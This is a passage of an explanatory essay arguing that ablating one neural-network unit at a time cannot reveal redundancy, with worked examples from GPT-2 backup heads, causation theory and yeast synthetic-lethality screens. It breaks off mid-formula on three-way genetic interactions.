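# Why redundancy cannot be found by ablating one unit at a time, and which experiments can find it

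## What ablation measures and what redundancy means

Ablation tests which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. An experimenter disables a part, runs the network again and measures how much worse it performs. Researchers constantly use ablation in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the computations inside trained networks. If performance drops, the part mattered. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the part may do nothing for the behaviour, or it may do a great deal while another part can do the same job in its absence. The second possibility is redundancy, and telling it from the first requires some care about what an ablation measures.

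### The parts of a transformer

Most of the relevant experiments on artificial networks use transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the rest of the computation as a series of additions to that vector. The running total at each position, called the *residual stream*, is the original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream.

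A layer makes two such additions. The first comes from its *attention heads*, which move information between positions. A head gives a weight to each position up to the current one, gathers information from those positions in proportion to their weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so an experimenter can disable one without affecting the others in that layer. The second addition comes from the *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron, also called a "feed-forward layer"), which processes each position separately and consists of *neurons*. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. One determines how strongly the neuron activates, and the other is the vector it adds to the stream when it does.

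A *unit* is a part of the network that the experimenter can ablate as a whole, such as a neuron, a head or a layer. These may not be the natural parts of the computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore ablate learned features instead, which are directions in the network's activity that a separately trained network identifies. A *channel* is a unit or group of units through which the network can produce a behaviour.

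### From logits to damage

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one number, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the model's probabilities. Only the logits at the last position decide the next token. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, that is also the only position with access to the whole input, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

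*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the *intact model*, with nothing ablated, gives "Rome" a probability of 90% and "Paris" 10%, and that disabling one head changes these to 60% and 40%. The size of this change depends on how it is measured.

The *logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here it falls from ln 9 ≈ 2.20 to ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, a loss of 1.79. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the two predictions across the whole vocabulary. For each token one multiplies the intact probability by the logarithm of the intact probability over the new one, and then adds everything up:

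0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

It is zero only when the two predictions agree exactly. Accuracy, finally, registers nothing at all, since "Rome" is still the top answer.

*Damage* is the loss in the chosen performance measure relative to the intact model, so the same ablation can do damage of 1.79, 0.23 or nothing, depending on the measure. A report of "no damage" in accuracy is therefore a weak statement. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. It follows the additive structure of the residual stream and is unaffected by units that raise the logits of both answers equally. Some heads work against the right answer, and removing one gives negative damage in logit difference but positive damage in KL divergence, which counts any change in the model's predictions as damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, likewise score the ablated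 model by how closely its predictions match the intact model's, not by whether it answers correctly.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose an attention head H brings information about the landmark to the last position of "The Colosseum is in" and so favours "Rome". To ablate H, the experimenter must replace its output with something that carries no information about this prompt.

*Zero ablation* replaces H's output with a vector of zeros. The experimenter runs the prompt with this substitution, lets every later layer compute from the altered stream, and compares the final logits with those from an unaltered run.

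*Mean ablation* replaces H's output on the Colosseum prompt with its average output over a reference set of prompts. The experimenter computes this average beforehand by running the model on the reference set. Li and Janson used 20,000 samples and kept a separate average for each token position.

In *resample ablation*, the experimenter draws another prompt, say "The Louvre is in", runs the model on it, and saves H's output. That saved output then replaces H's output in the Colosseum run. One draw can be unrepresentative, so experimenters usually repeat this over many draws and average the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda deliberately choose a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect, and also call the procedure *noising*.

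Zero, mean and resample ablation measure different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and the part specific to the present input. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation removes only the specific part. Resample ablation replaces the specific part with that of another prompt. Suppose that H adds 2 to the Rome-minus-Paris logit difference on the Colosseum prompt, 0.5 on average over the reference set, and −2 on the Louvre prompt, and that no later unit reacts to the change. Zero ablation does damage of 2, mean ablation 1.5, and resampling from the Louvre prompt 4, because H now pushes towards "Paris". Averaged over enough draws from the reference set, the damage from resampling is also 1.5. In a real network later units do react, so this average generally differs from the damage done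 by mean ablation.

An extreme case is a head that adds the same vector whatever the input. Zero ablation can make such a head look vital, but mean ablation does no damage because it leaves the head's output unchanged. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses this contrast to judge the first-layer heads of a small model. Mean ablation raised the model's squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper concludes that these heads depend little on their inputs. That conclusion seems fair in absolute terms, although the error doubled.

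The ablation method's effect on measured damage varies a lot, so a damage figure is hard to interpret unless the method is named. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, removing the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reduced performance by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, a difference within the spread between runs. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that in a smaller reasoning model, mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another. Li and Janson compared methods on single heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. Their own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant replacement that does the least damage. For the median unit, that damage was only 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that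 from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. They attribute the excess damage under the other methods to misleading information that the replacement value introduces, a distortion that also affects redundancy tests.

### Redundancy as a relation

Two or more channels are redundant for a behaviour when each can support it, wholly or partly, if the others are missing. Redundancy is a relation between channels, so a description of one head as redundant is incomplete unless it includes the behaviour and the other channels that can support it.

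Two neurons can be redundant for some inputs and not for others. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a third that predicts names of countries. The first two may have nearly the same effect on a narrow set of questions, where either could replace the other, but their effects would differ on a wider set. Whether they are redundant therefore cannot be determined from facts about either neuron alone.

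A cellar takes in ten litres of water a minute and has two pumps, A and B. If someone unplugs B and the floor stays dry, several things could explain it.

B may be *idle*. Its hose never reached the water, so unplugging it makes no difference now and would make none if A failed.

Alternatively, both pumps run all the time, and either could clear the ten litres alone. This is *overdetermination*, in which several channels are active at once and each is sufficient. In the standard example from the philosophy of causation, which Mueller takes from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time. The bottle would still have broken if either of them had not thrown. In a network, two neurons might each be enough to drive a third close to its maximum, so that either adds almost nothing while the other is active.

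In *preemption*, one channel produces the effect and a backup acts only when the first is missing. B has a float switch that starts it when the water rises, but the water never rises while A is running. In the bottle story, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. A *backup unit* in a network is one whose contribution to a behaviour grows when another unit is removed. If later units change in this way within the same run of the model, and the behaviour partly recovers, this is called *self-repair*.

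The last case is *partial redundancy*. B can clear only seven litres a minute, so with A unplugged three litres a minute stay on the floor. Partial redundancy varies in degree and can accompany either overdetermination or preemption. It may well be usual in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup behaviour as lossy and cite the 2023 paper that named this behaviour the Hydra effect, which found that later units made up about 0.7 of a lost contribution.

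An ordinary division of labour differs from all of these cases. If each pump clears five litres a minute and can do no more, unplugging either one leaves five litres a minute uncleared, so the removal test correctly measures that pump's contribution. Mueller thinks that multiple causes in neural networks are mostly of this additive kind. He also wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were documented examples of preemption.

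The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help to write that name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the logit difference between the right and the wrong name by only 0.28, about 11% of its intact value of 2.57. The change is small because eight backup heads compensate.

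Mueller writes that under preemption, simple ablation would find the first channel and miss only the backup. This is true only to the extent that the backup fails to replace the first channel. If B could clear all ten litres, unplugging either pump alone would leave the floor dry, and the removal test would miss both. Ablating the name movers has a small enough visible effect that a study with a strict threshold could discard these heads, even though the model normally relies on them.

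### What depends on the answer

Researchers use ablation results to name the parts responsible for a behaviour, often as a *circuit*, a subset of units and connections proposed as the explanation of that behaviour. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* makes a reasonable case that its five selected heads matter for GSM8K, since ablating them lowers performance by 40.6%, compared with only about 6% for five random heads. But the absence of damage from ablating other units is much weaker evidence that nothing else matters. Mueller adds that if networks encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, single ablations will consistently miss those kinds.

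Ablation also guides pruning, the removal of parts to make a model smaller or faster. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how Michel and colleagues in 2019 tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed very little. Heads that the model can spare one at a time may not be safe to delete together, because they may include both members of a redundant pair, and deleting both would remove the last working channel.

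Sometimes an experimenter ablates units to remove a behaviour and wants to know whether that worked. Someone who ablated the three name movers to stop GPT-2 small from picking the right name would find the behaviour almost unchanged. If these were the wrong heads, the experimenter needs to search elsewhere in the intact model. But they may have been the right heads, with the backups taking over, and finding those backups requires searching the model while the three heads are still ablated.

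## Why removing one unit cannot show redundancy

Two units, A and B, can each be on or off, which gives four versions of the network to measure: both on, only A off, only B off, and both off. A study that removes one unit at a time measures the first three. It never measures the network with both units off, which may be the only version where a redundant pair differs from a pair that does nothing.

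### The four cells

Suppose performance is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the behaviour is gone. The table gives four idealised pairs of units. The last column is the *interaction*, the damage from removing both units minus the sum of the damages from removing each one alone.

| Pair | Both on | A off | B off | Both off | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
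| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Idle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Serial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

In the serial pair, A passes its result to B and the behaviour needs both. Removing either unit eliminates the behaviour, so adding the damage from the two single removals counts the same loss twice, and the interaction is negative.

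The redundant and idle pairs have the same values in the first three cells, so any score computed from those three values is the same for both pairs. A larger sample only estimates these equal values more precisely. Different prompts or a more sensitive measure can help only if they reveal a difference between the pairs' values, for instance because one unit replaces the other imperfectly on some inputs.

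Written in terms of performance P, the interaction is

P(A off) + P(B off) − P(both on) − P(both off).

Single removals supply three of these terms and leave the fourth completely open.

The problem also affects units whose removal does damage. Suppose that removing A alone does 0.3 damage and removing B alone also does 0.3. These results are consistent with at least three cases. If removing both does 0.6 damage, the two contribute separately and the interaction is 0. If removing both does 1.0 damage, the interaction is +0.4, because each unit partly compensates when only the other is removed. If both units are on one path, removing both could do just 0.3 damage, with an interaction of −0.3.

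The single damages do limit how large the interaction can be. If performance can't fall below 0 and removing more units never improves it, the joint damage must lie between the larger single damage and 1. With two damages of 0.3, the interaction can then be anything from −0.3 to +0.4. A positive interaction is impossible only when the single damages add up to the whole performance, as they do for the additive pair. Even this exception requires a measure that can't fall below 0. Accuracy can't, but the logit difference does when the model comes to prefer the wrong answer.

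### More than two units

Removing pairs of units doesn't solve the problem in general. If any one of m interchangeable units is enough, removing fewer than m of them causes no damage, because at least one working unit remains. The result is the same as if all m were idle.

With three such units, all single damages and all pairwise interactions are zero. Gong and colleagues use a standard formula, the Möbius transform, to extend the interaction to larger sets. For three units, writing D for damage, it gives

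D(ABC) − D(AB) − D(AC) − D(BC) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C).

Here D(ABC) is 1 and every other term is 0, so the whole effect is a three-way interaction of size 1, which testing pairs cannot detect.

More generally, a behaviour may need any k of m units. It then survives the removal of any m − k units and fails when one more is removed. If any two of five heads are enough, removing any one, two or three heads looks harmless, and removing any four destroys the behaviour.

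Reliability engineers call a group of components a cut set if their joint failure stops the system. It is a *minimal cut set* if no smaller group inside it would also stop the system. Suppose that the two cellar pumps run off one power cable and that either pump can keep the floor dry. The minimal cut sets are the cable on its own and the two pumps together. The cable and one pump also form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the cable's failure alone stops the system.

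Removing units one at a time finds exactly the minimal cut sets that have one member. If removing a unit does no damage, the unit may belong to a larger minimal cut set, or it may be idle, meaning that it belongs to none. We also learn fairly little about individual units from one large joint ablation that destroys a behaviour, because the ablated group contains at least one minimal cut set but may also contain any number of idle units.

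The idea of a minimal cut set needs some adjustment for neural networks, because engineers usually assume that a system either works or fails and that a further failure never repairs it. A network's performance falls by degrees, so the experimenter has to choose a level below which the behaviour counts as gone, and the minimal cut sets depend on that choice. Removing another head can also restore part of the behaviour, if that head was pushing the output away from the right answer.

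### A backup that looks irrelevant

Besides single damage, an experimenter can measure a unit's activation and its derivative (the rate at which the output changes when the unit's activation changes slightly) in the intact model, but these measurements need not distinguish a backup from an irrelevant unit. Gong and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1 by constructing a model in which a dormant backup b and an irrelevant unit n have the same activation, the same derivative and the same single damage.

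The construction is short. Let q be 1 when the primary path is present and 0 when the experimenter removes it. Both b and n have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q) × a_b] × w,

where a_b is the activation of b, w is a contribution that changes the model's prediction, and z_base collects everything else. The irrelevant unit n doesn't appear in the formula.

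In the intact model q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 regardless of b, and ablating b changes nothing. The derivative with respect to a_b is (1 − q) × w, which is zero. Unit n also has zero damage and a zero derivative, so any score computed from these measurements must rank b and n equally.

Removing the primary path sets q to 0, which reduces the bracket to a_b. Since a_b is 1, b supplies the whole missing contribution and the output still doesn't change. Removing b as well takes the bracket to 0 and w disappears, whereas removing n instead makes no difference.

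Across the four cells the bracket takes the values 1, 1, 1 and 0, the same as the redundant pair in the table. Removing the primary path alone also does no damage, and the derivative with respect to q is (1 − a_b) × w, which is again zero. Either test would therefore miss both channels in the intact model.

Proposition 1 is an existence proof, and real backups are not usually hidden this well. The best intact-model score that Gong and colleagues tested on the known backup heads of GPT-2 small reached 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The proposition also covers only measurements of one unit at a time. Someone who could read the formula from the network's weights would see the redundancy without any experiment, but that is generally much harder in a real transformer than running another ablation.

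### Why gradients inherit the limit

Ablating every unit separately is slow in a large model, so researchers often use derivatives to estimate the damage. In *attribution patching*, for example, they multiply the derivative of the output with respect to a unit's activation by the change in that activation that an ablation would cause. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all units.

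Such a score approximates the single damage. Even a perfect approximation would only reproduce the values in the "A off" and "B off" cells, and these don't determine the result with both off.

Gradients can do much worse than single ablation. Mueller describes two neurons that push a third onto the upper part of a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 1. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the third neuron's output is σ(10A + 10B − 5), where σ is the logistic function and A and B, the activations of the first two neurons, are both 1. The output is then almost exactly 1. Turning off one neuron lowers it to 0.9933, and turning off both lowers it to 0.0067.

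The single damage is therefore 0.0067 and the joint damage is 0.9933, which gives an interaction of 0.98. The derivative with respect to A in the intact model is about 0.000003. A gradient score would underestimate the single damage by a factor of about 2,000, because the curve is nearly flat where the derivative is taken but steep further down.

Proposition 1 doesn't apply to a *mixed* second derivative, which measures how the sensitivity to A changes as B changes, because it involves two units. In Gong and colleagues' construction, the mixed derivative with respect to q and a_b is −w, so it would reveal the backup. On the logistic plateau, however, the mixed derivative is about −0.00003, which the experimenter would very probably dismiss. A local measurement can therefore miss redundancy even when it involves both units.

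### What a second channel adds

To establish redundancy by experiment, one has to involve a second channel in one of three ways:

- *Remove it.* The experimenter ablates A and B together and so measures the missing cell.
- *Restore it.* Starting with both channels disabled, the experimenter switches one back on. In a redundant pair, either unit brings the behaviour back alone. In an additive pair each brings back half, and in a serial pair neither brings back anything.
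- *Read it.* The experimenter ablates A and measures whether B's contribution grows. This can expose a backup that reacts to the loss, but two units that were both fully active from the start may show no change.

A comparison that takes less compute and doesn't require choosing pairs is between the damage from removing a whole group of units and the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. If the two numbers differ, some units in the group interact. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven heads' separate effects.

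Comparing the sum of the separate damages with the joint damage can't show which heads interact. Eleven heads form 55 pairs and 2,036 groups of two or more, and the excess damage could come from any of them. Suppose that removing any one of four heads, A, B, C and D, does no damage, but removing all four destroys a behaviour. Any one of the four might be enough for the behaviour. Or the behaviour might need two steps, with A and B interchangeable in one and C and D in the other, or with A and C interchangeable in one and B and D in the other. In all three cases, the separate damages sum to 0 and the joint damage is 1.

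Agreement between the sum of the single damages and the damage from removing all the units together is also inconclusive, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. For example, a redundant pair might contribute 1 to the logit difference and a separate serial pair another 1. Removing either unit of the redundant pair alone does no damage, and removing either unit of the serial pair alone lowers the logit difference by 1, so the four single damages sum to 2. Removing all four units together also lowers it by 2, even though both pairs interact.

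### Causes that are not necessary

Philosophers encountered the same problem when they tried to define causation. In 1973, David Lewis proposed that when two events c and e both happen, e causally depends on c if e would not have happened without c. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. Ablating one unit applies this test to the unit and a behaviour.

Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, because of cases of preemption (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). In one such case, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, holds back. The first assassin caused the death, but it didn't depend on her taking aim, since her partner would otherwise have fired.

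Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of dependences. The bullet in mid-flight depends on the assassin's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then her partner has given up. The nearest equivalent in a network would be to delete A's output only after it has reached the backup. The backup then stays inactive, so the loss becomes visible. This method identifies the unit that produced the effect, but it doesn't identify the backup.

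The chain of dependence breaks in the version of Ned Hall's example where Suzy's rock reaches the bottle just before Billy's. Billy's rock is still on its way when the bottle breaks, so the shattering never depends on Suzy's rock. Lewis thought cases where both causes take effect at the same time were unsuitable for testing a theory, because people have no clear judgement about them.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead proposed testing one cause while holding another off. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would be enough to start. The fire depends on the lightning if the arsonist doesn't drop the match, and on the match if lightning doesn't strike. In the table's terms, this means comparing one unit off with both off.

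When applied to the two throwers, the remedy gives too many causes. Suzy's throw correctly counts as a cause, because the shattering depends on it if Billy doesn't throw. But Billy's throw also counts, because the shattering depends on it if Suzy doesn't throw, even though his rock never touched the bottle. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) deals with this by restricting the contingencies, so that when one changes the suspected cause, one may hold other variables only at the values they actually had.

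For this to work, the description must include whether each rock hits. Billy's rock hits only if he throws it and Suzy's hasn't hit first, so here it misses. If we hold that miss fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, and none of the permitted contingencies changes this. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through the same case and also finds that Suzy's throw passes the test only when Billy's miss is held fixed, and that Billy's throw never passes.

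In a network, holding Billy's miss fixed means ablating A while clamping B to its activation in the intact run. This is the right test of which unit the intact model relied on. A search for redundancy is supposed to find Billy as well, so the contingency to try is the one Halpern excludes, in which Suzy doesn't throw.

If the two rocks arrive together, neither throw is a cause on its own under Halpern's restriction, because the other throw, held at its actual value, still breaks the bottle. The two throws together are a cause, because changing both saves the bottle and changing only one doesn't. Halpern calls each throw *part* of a cause. His requirement that no smaller set be sufficient resembles the definition of a minimal cut set, but his definition also lets the experimenter hold other variables fixed.

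Even a joint test's result depends on what replaces the removed cause. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. If the alternative for each woman is to give nothing, Bob dies from both doses together or from Julie's alone, and survives with Jane's alone or with neither. Counting death as 1 and survival as 0, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, and Jane's dose appears to have no effect.

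Suppose instead that Julie's only alternative is to give half a dose. If Jane gives nothing, Bob still dies. If only Julie's dose is reduced, he also dies, from two half doses. If both changes are made, he receives half a dose and lives. The values are now 1, 1, 1 and 0, the pattern of a redundant pair, although the actual poisoning is unchanged. Dyrkolbotn objects that whether Jane's act is a cause shouldn't depend on Julie's options, and he criticises Halpern's 2015 definition for making Jane a cause in one case and not in the other.

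The same is true of ablation. Zero ablation is like giving no dose, and mean ablation might be like giving half a dose, if a unit's average output is half its present output. Two experimenters, one using each method, could therefore ablate the same pair of units, measure all four cells correctly, and get interactions of 0 and 1.

### Mueller's argument about neural networks

Mueller applies this literature to interpretability research. He argues that simultaneous sufficient causes are rare in everyday life, but that a network's MLP layer contains many neurons that act at the same time, some of which are likely to have similar effects. He cites earlier findings that redundancy is common in trained networks, even for grammatical agreement, and notes that engineers can prune models, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without losing much performance. He concludes that methods based on ablation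 probably have much lower *recall* than researchers expect, meaning that they find a smaller share of the parts that matter. Nobody knows how many parts these methods miss, or what kind.

Pruning results alone can't establish redundancy. If a model still performs well after many of its parts are removed, those parts may have had backups, or they may have been unused.

Mueller expects preemption to be easier to find than overdetermination, because a researcher who already knows the primary unit can start from there. In the overdetermined case neither unit stands out, so she must search over sets of units. He accepts that testing every combination is infeasible and suggests greedy search, which builds up a set one unit at a time, as a compromise. But if no single removal does any damage, greedy search has no basis for choosing the first unit.

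His other main proposal is to intervene in both directions, by ablating active units and injecting high activations into inactive ones. A unit would count as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or if injecting activation into it produces the behaviour. Either member of a redundant pair could pass the injection test if the other is inactive at the time. He also recommends using more varied inputs, which may engage one channel and not the other. Finally, he recommends building small artificial models with overdetermination and preemption, to check whether a method finds the known redundancy.

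He considers giving up counterfactual tests but decides against it, because theories that define causes by regular association can't separate causation from correlation. Experimenters can also set any activation in a network to any value, a degree of control scientists rarely have elsewhere. His decision seems right, because the four-cell argument is an objection to intervening on one unit at a time, and the remedy is to intervene on several at once.

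One objection Mueller answers is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many possible causes. He replies that ablating one unit at a time may miss some kinds of phenomena more than others, which would make researchers' picture of the network biased as well as incomplete. He offers no evidence about which phenomena are affected, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume the loss is harmless before anyone has measured it.

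The other objection is that the rock-throwing cases assume all-or-nothing causes, whereas networks are continuous. Removing a unit with a partial backup will usually do at least some damage, so a sufficiently fine measure should detect it. Lewis moved in this direction in 2000, when he redefined causation as *influence*. One event influences another if changes in whether, when or how it happens would change whether, when or how the other happens. If Suzy's rock had been slightly lighter, the bottle would have broken slightly differently, but a lighter rock from Billy would have made no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that this theory counts too much as a cause. For example, a man who eats dinner before swallowing poison dies more slowly, so the theory counts the dinner as a cause of his death, though few people would say it killed him.

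Mueller grants that continuous measures make partial causes easier to handle, but says that units with overlapping effects are still hard to recover one at a time. Researchers also usually set a threshold and discard units whose effects fall below it, which turns the continuous measure back into a yes-or-no one. In the logistic example above, a threshold of 1% would exclude both neurons, although together they account for almost the entire output.

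A stronger reply doesn't depend on thresholds. If ablating each of two units alone causes damage of exactly 0.3, measured without error, ablating both together could cause damage of 0.6 or 1.0. Continuous measurement of single ablations can therefore show that a unit does something, but not how much of its work another unit would take over.

Mueller weakens his case more when he concedes that he thinks joint causes in networks are mostly additive. If he is right, single ablation can discover each of them. In 2024 he cited a demonstration that overdetermination was possible in language models, but he could cite no confirmed case, and he was unsure in which settings researchers would miss simultaneous causes.

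That leaves the size of the problem open, and published circuits are a poor guide to it because researchers found many of them with methods that readily detect additive contributions. Gong and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which standard circuit discovery could omit redundant paths, each sufficient on its own. Additive causes would therefore be overrepresented among known circuits even if overdetermination were common.

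## Double knockouts and two-sided lesions in biology

Geneticists ran into the limits of single deletions long before researchers began ablating attention heads. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018) report that about 1,000 of the roughly 6,000 genes in baker's yeast are *essential*, meaning that deleting any one of them kills the cell. Deleting any one of another 1,000 or so slows growth. The remaining 4,000 appear dispensable when deleted one at a time under standard laboratory conditions.

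### Synthetic lethality

Two genes are *synthetically lethal* if a cell survives losing either one but dies if it loses both. When performance is measured by survival, they are the redundant pair in the four-cell table. Doctors already use this effect to treat cancer. The best clinical example, according to *A compendium of synthetic lethal gene pairs*, is the drugs that inhibit PARP, an enzyme that tumours need to survive when they lack certain DNA-repair genes, such as BRCA1. Normal cells still have those genes, so they tolerate the drugs better.

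*A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2016) tested most of the possible pairs of yeast genes. An automated procedure crossed a strain lacking one gene with an array of strains that each lacked a different gene, then selected the offspring that lacked both. Because deleting an essential gene would kill the cell, the study used versions of these genes that work only partly at the chosen temperature. Colony size measured each strain's *fitness*, meaning how well it grows.

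They built about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. About 550,000 pairs grew worse than expected from the two single mutants, which geneticists call a *negative* interaction, and about 350,000 grew better. (The interaction defined earlier has the opposite sign because it counts extra damage.) Kuzmin and colleagues put the number of synthetically lethal pairs of nonessential genes at about 10,000, fewer than one pair in a thousand. Complete redundancy between two genes is therefore rare in yeast, but weaker negative interactions are common, and the average gene had about 100 of them.

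Many of these interactions don't indicate redundancy. Among essential genes whose products belong to the same protein complex, 63% of pairs interacted negatively. Costanzo and colleagues attribute this to the cell being less able to tolerate several partial defects in one essential complex or pathway. The two genes supply different parts of the complex, and neither can replace the other. For nonessential complexes, where the experimenters deleted the genes entirely, losing two members often did about as much harm as losing one, which is the serial pattern. Partly disabling two units can therefore make a serial pair look redundant, which is a good reason to remove units completely.

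Testing pairs also misses larger redundant groups, as expected from the argument about m interchangeable units. In one family of yeast transporter proteins, many genes can substitute for one another, yet they showed fewer pairwise interactions than most genes. Measuring redundancy by the number of interactions would therefore rank this family near the bottom.

A double deletion doesn't show whether both channels were active beforehand. Ghim, Goh and Kahng, in *Lethality and synthetic lethality in the genome-wide metabolic network of Escherichia coli*, used a computer model of the bacterium's metabolism that gives the rate of every reaction. With glucose as the food source, they found 55 pairs of reactions where removing both was lethal but removing either one alone was not. In 25 pairs, both reactions ran in the intact model, as in overdetermination. In the other 30, one ran and the other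 was an unused backup, as in preemption. This split is less certain than the total, because several sets of reaction rates can give the same maximum growth and the program picks one of them. A reaction's rate in the intact model was also unrelated to whether removing it alone was lethal, since many of the fastest reactions had backups.

### The expected damage from two deletions

To call a double mutant worse than expected, one needs an expected value. Yeast geneticists usually multiply. If the intact strain has fitness 1 and the single mutants have fitness f_A and f_B, the expected fitness of the double mutant is f_A × f_B, and the interaction is

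f_AB − f_A × f_B.

This model assumes that each deletion removes a fixed *proportion* of the remaining fitness. The interaction used for ablation so far assumes that each removal subtracts a fixed *amount*, so the expected fitness after both is f_A + f_B − 1.

Suppose that deleting gene A lowers fitness to 0.8 and deleting gene B lowers it to 0.7. The multiplicative baseline predicts a fitness of 0.56 for the double mutant, and the additive baseline predicts 0.50. If the measured fitness is 0.53, the genes appear partly redundant under the multiplicative baseline, because the double mutant is less fit than predicted, and partly serial under the additive baseline, because it is fitter than predicted.

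The gap between the baselines is (1 − f_A) × (1 − f_B), the product of the two single damages. It is zero when either deletion alone is harmless. The choice of baseline therefore can't create or hide a perfectly redundant pair, but it matters a great deal for partial redundancy between two units when deleting either one does visible damage.

The appropriate baseline depends on the measure. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, note that researchers typically add effects when they measure growth rates and multiply them when they measure population size. These can be the same assumption. A population's size depends exponentially on its growth rate, so subtracting a fixed amount from the rate divides the size after a given time by a fixed factor. Similarly, the logit difference is on a logarithmic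 scale, so adding damages means multiplying the factors by which the ratio of the two answers' probabilities falls.

Sometimes neither an additive nor a multiplicative rule fits every gene. *Condition-specific genetic interaction maps reveal crosstalk* describes yeast strains in which deleting one gene raised the level of a stress protein by a roughly constant amount in most genetic backgrounds, while deleting another raised it by about 50%. A model that gave each deletion both an additive and a multiplicative effect explained about 10% more of the variance than models that used only one rule.

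### Deleting three genes

Kuzmin and colleagues extended the yeast method to triple mutants. They crossed 182 double mutants, each with two genes deleted or weakened, with an array of 1,182 single mutants. They also crossed the corresponding single mutants with the same array, because isolating a three-way effect requires knowing the fitness of every single and double mutant that makes up the triple.

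The screen of 195,666 triple mutants found 3,196 negative three-way interactions. About a third occurred where the double-mutant controls showed no corresponding interaction, and the rest made an existing pairwise interaction worse. A detailed check of one gene pair suggested that the screen missed about 40% of true interactions and that about 20% of its hits were false. Most of the chosen genes had no duplicates, so the screen provides little evidence about families of interchangeable copies.

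Three-way interactions were about 25% weaker than pairwise ones and about a third as frequent. But yeast has some 36 billion possible gene triples and only 18 million pairs, and Kuzmin and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that there are roughly 100 times as many three-way interactions as pairwise ones.

Their estimate of the smallest workable genome bears directly on pruning. Only about 20% of yeast genes are individually essential, but a viable cell would need more than 70% of its genes once pairwise interactions are included. Three-way interactions could push the figure close to 100% for a cell that grows normally. This too is an extrapolation, but in practice bacterial geneticists obtained a living *Mycoplasma* with a minimal genome only after resolving lethal combinations of genes that had each seemed dispensable.

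With three deletions the baseline becomes more troublesome. Kuzmin and colleagues start from the product of the three single fitness values, add a correction for each pairwise interaction, and subtract the result from the observed fitness. Chitra and colleagues object that this mixes two scales, because it takes *differences* from a model in which effects multiply. They use ratios throughout, so that the expected value is

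(f_AB × f_AC × f_BC) / (f_A × f_B × f_C).

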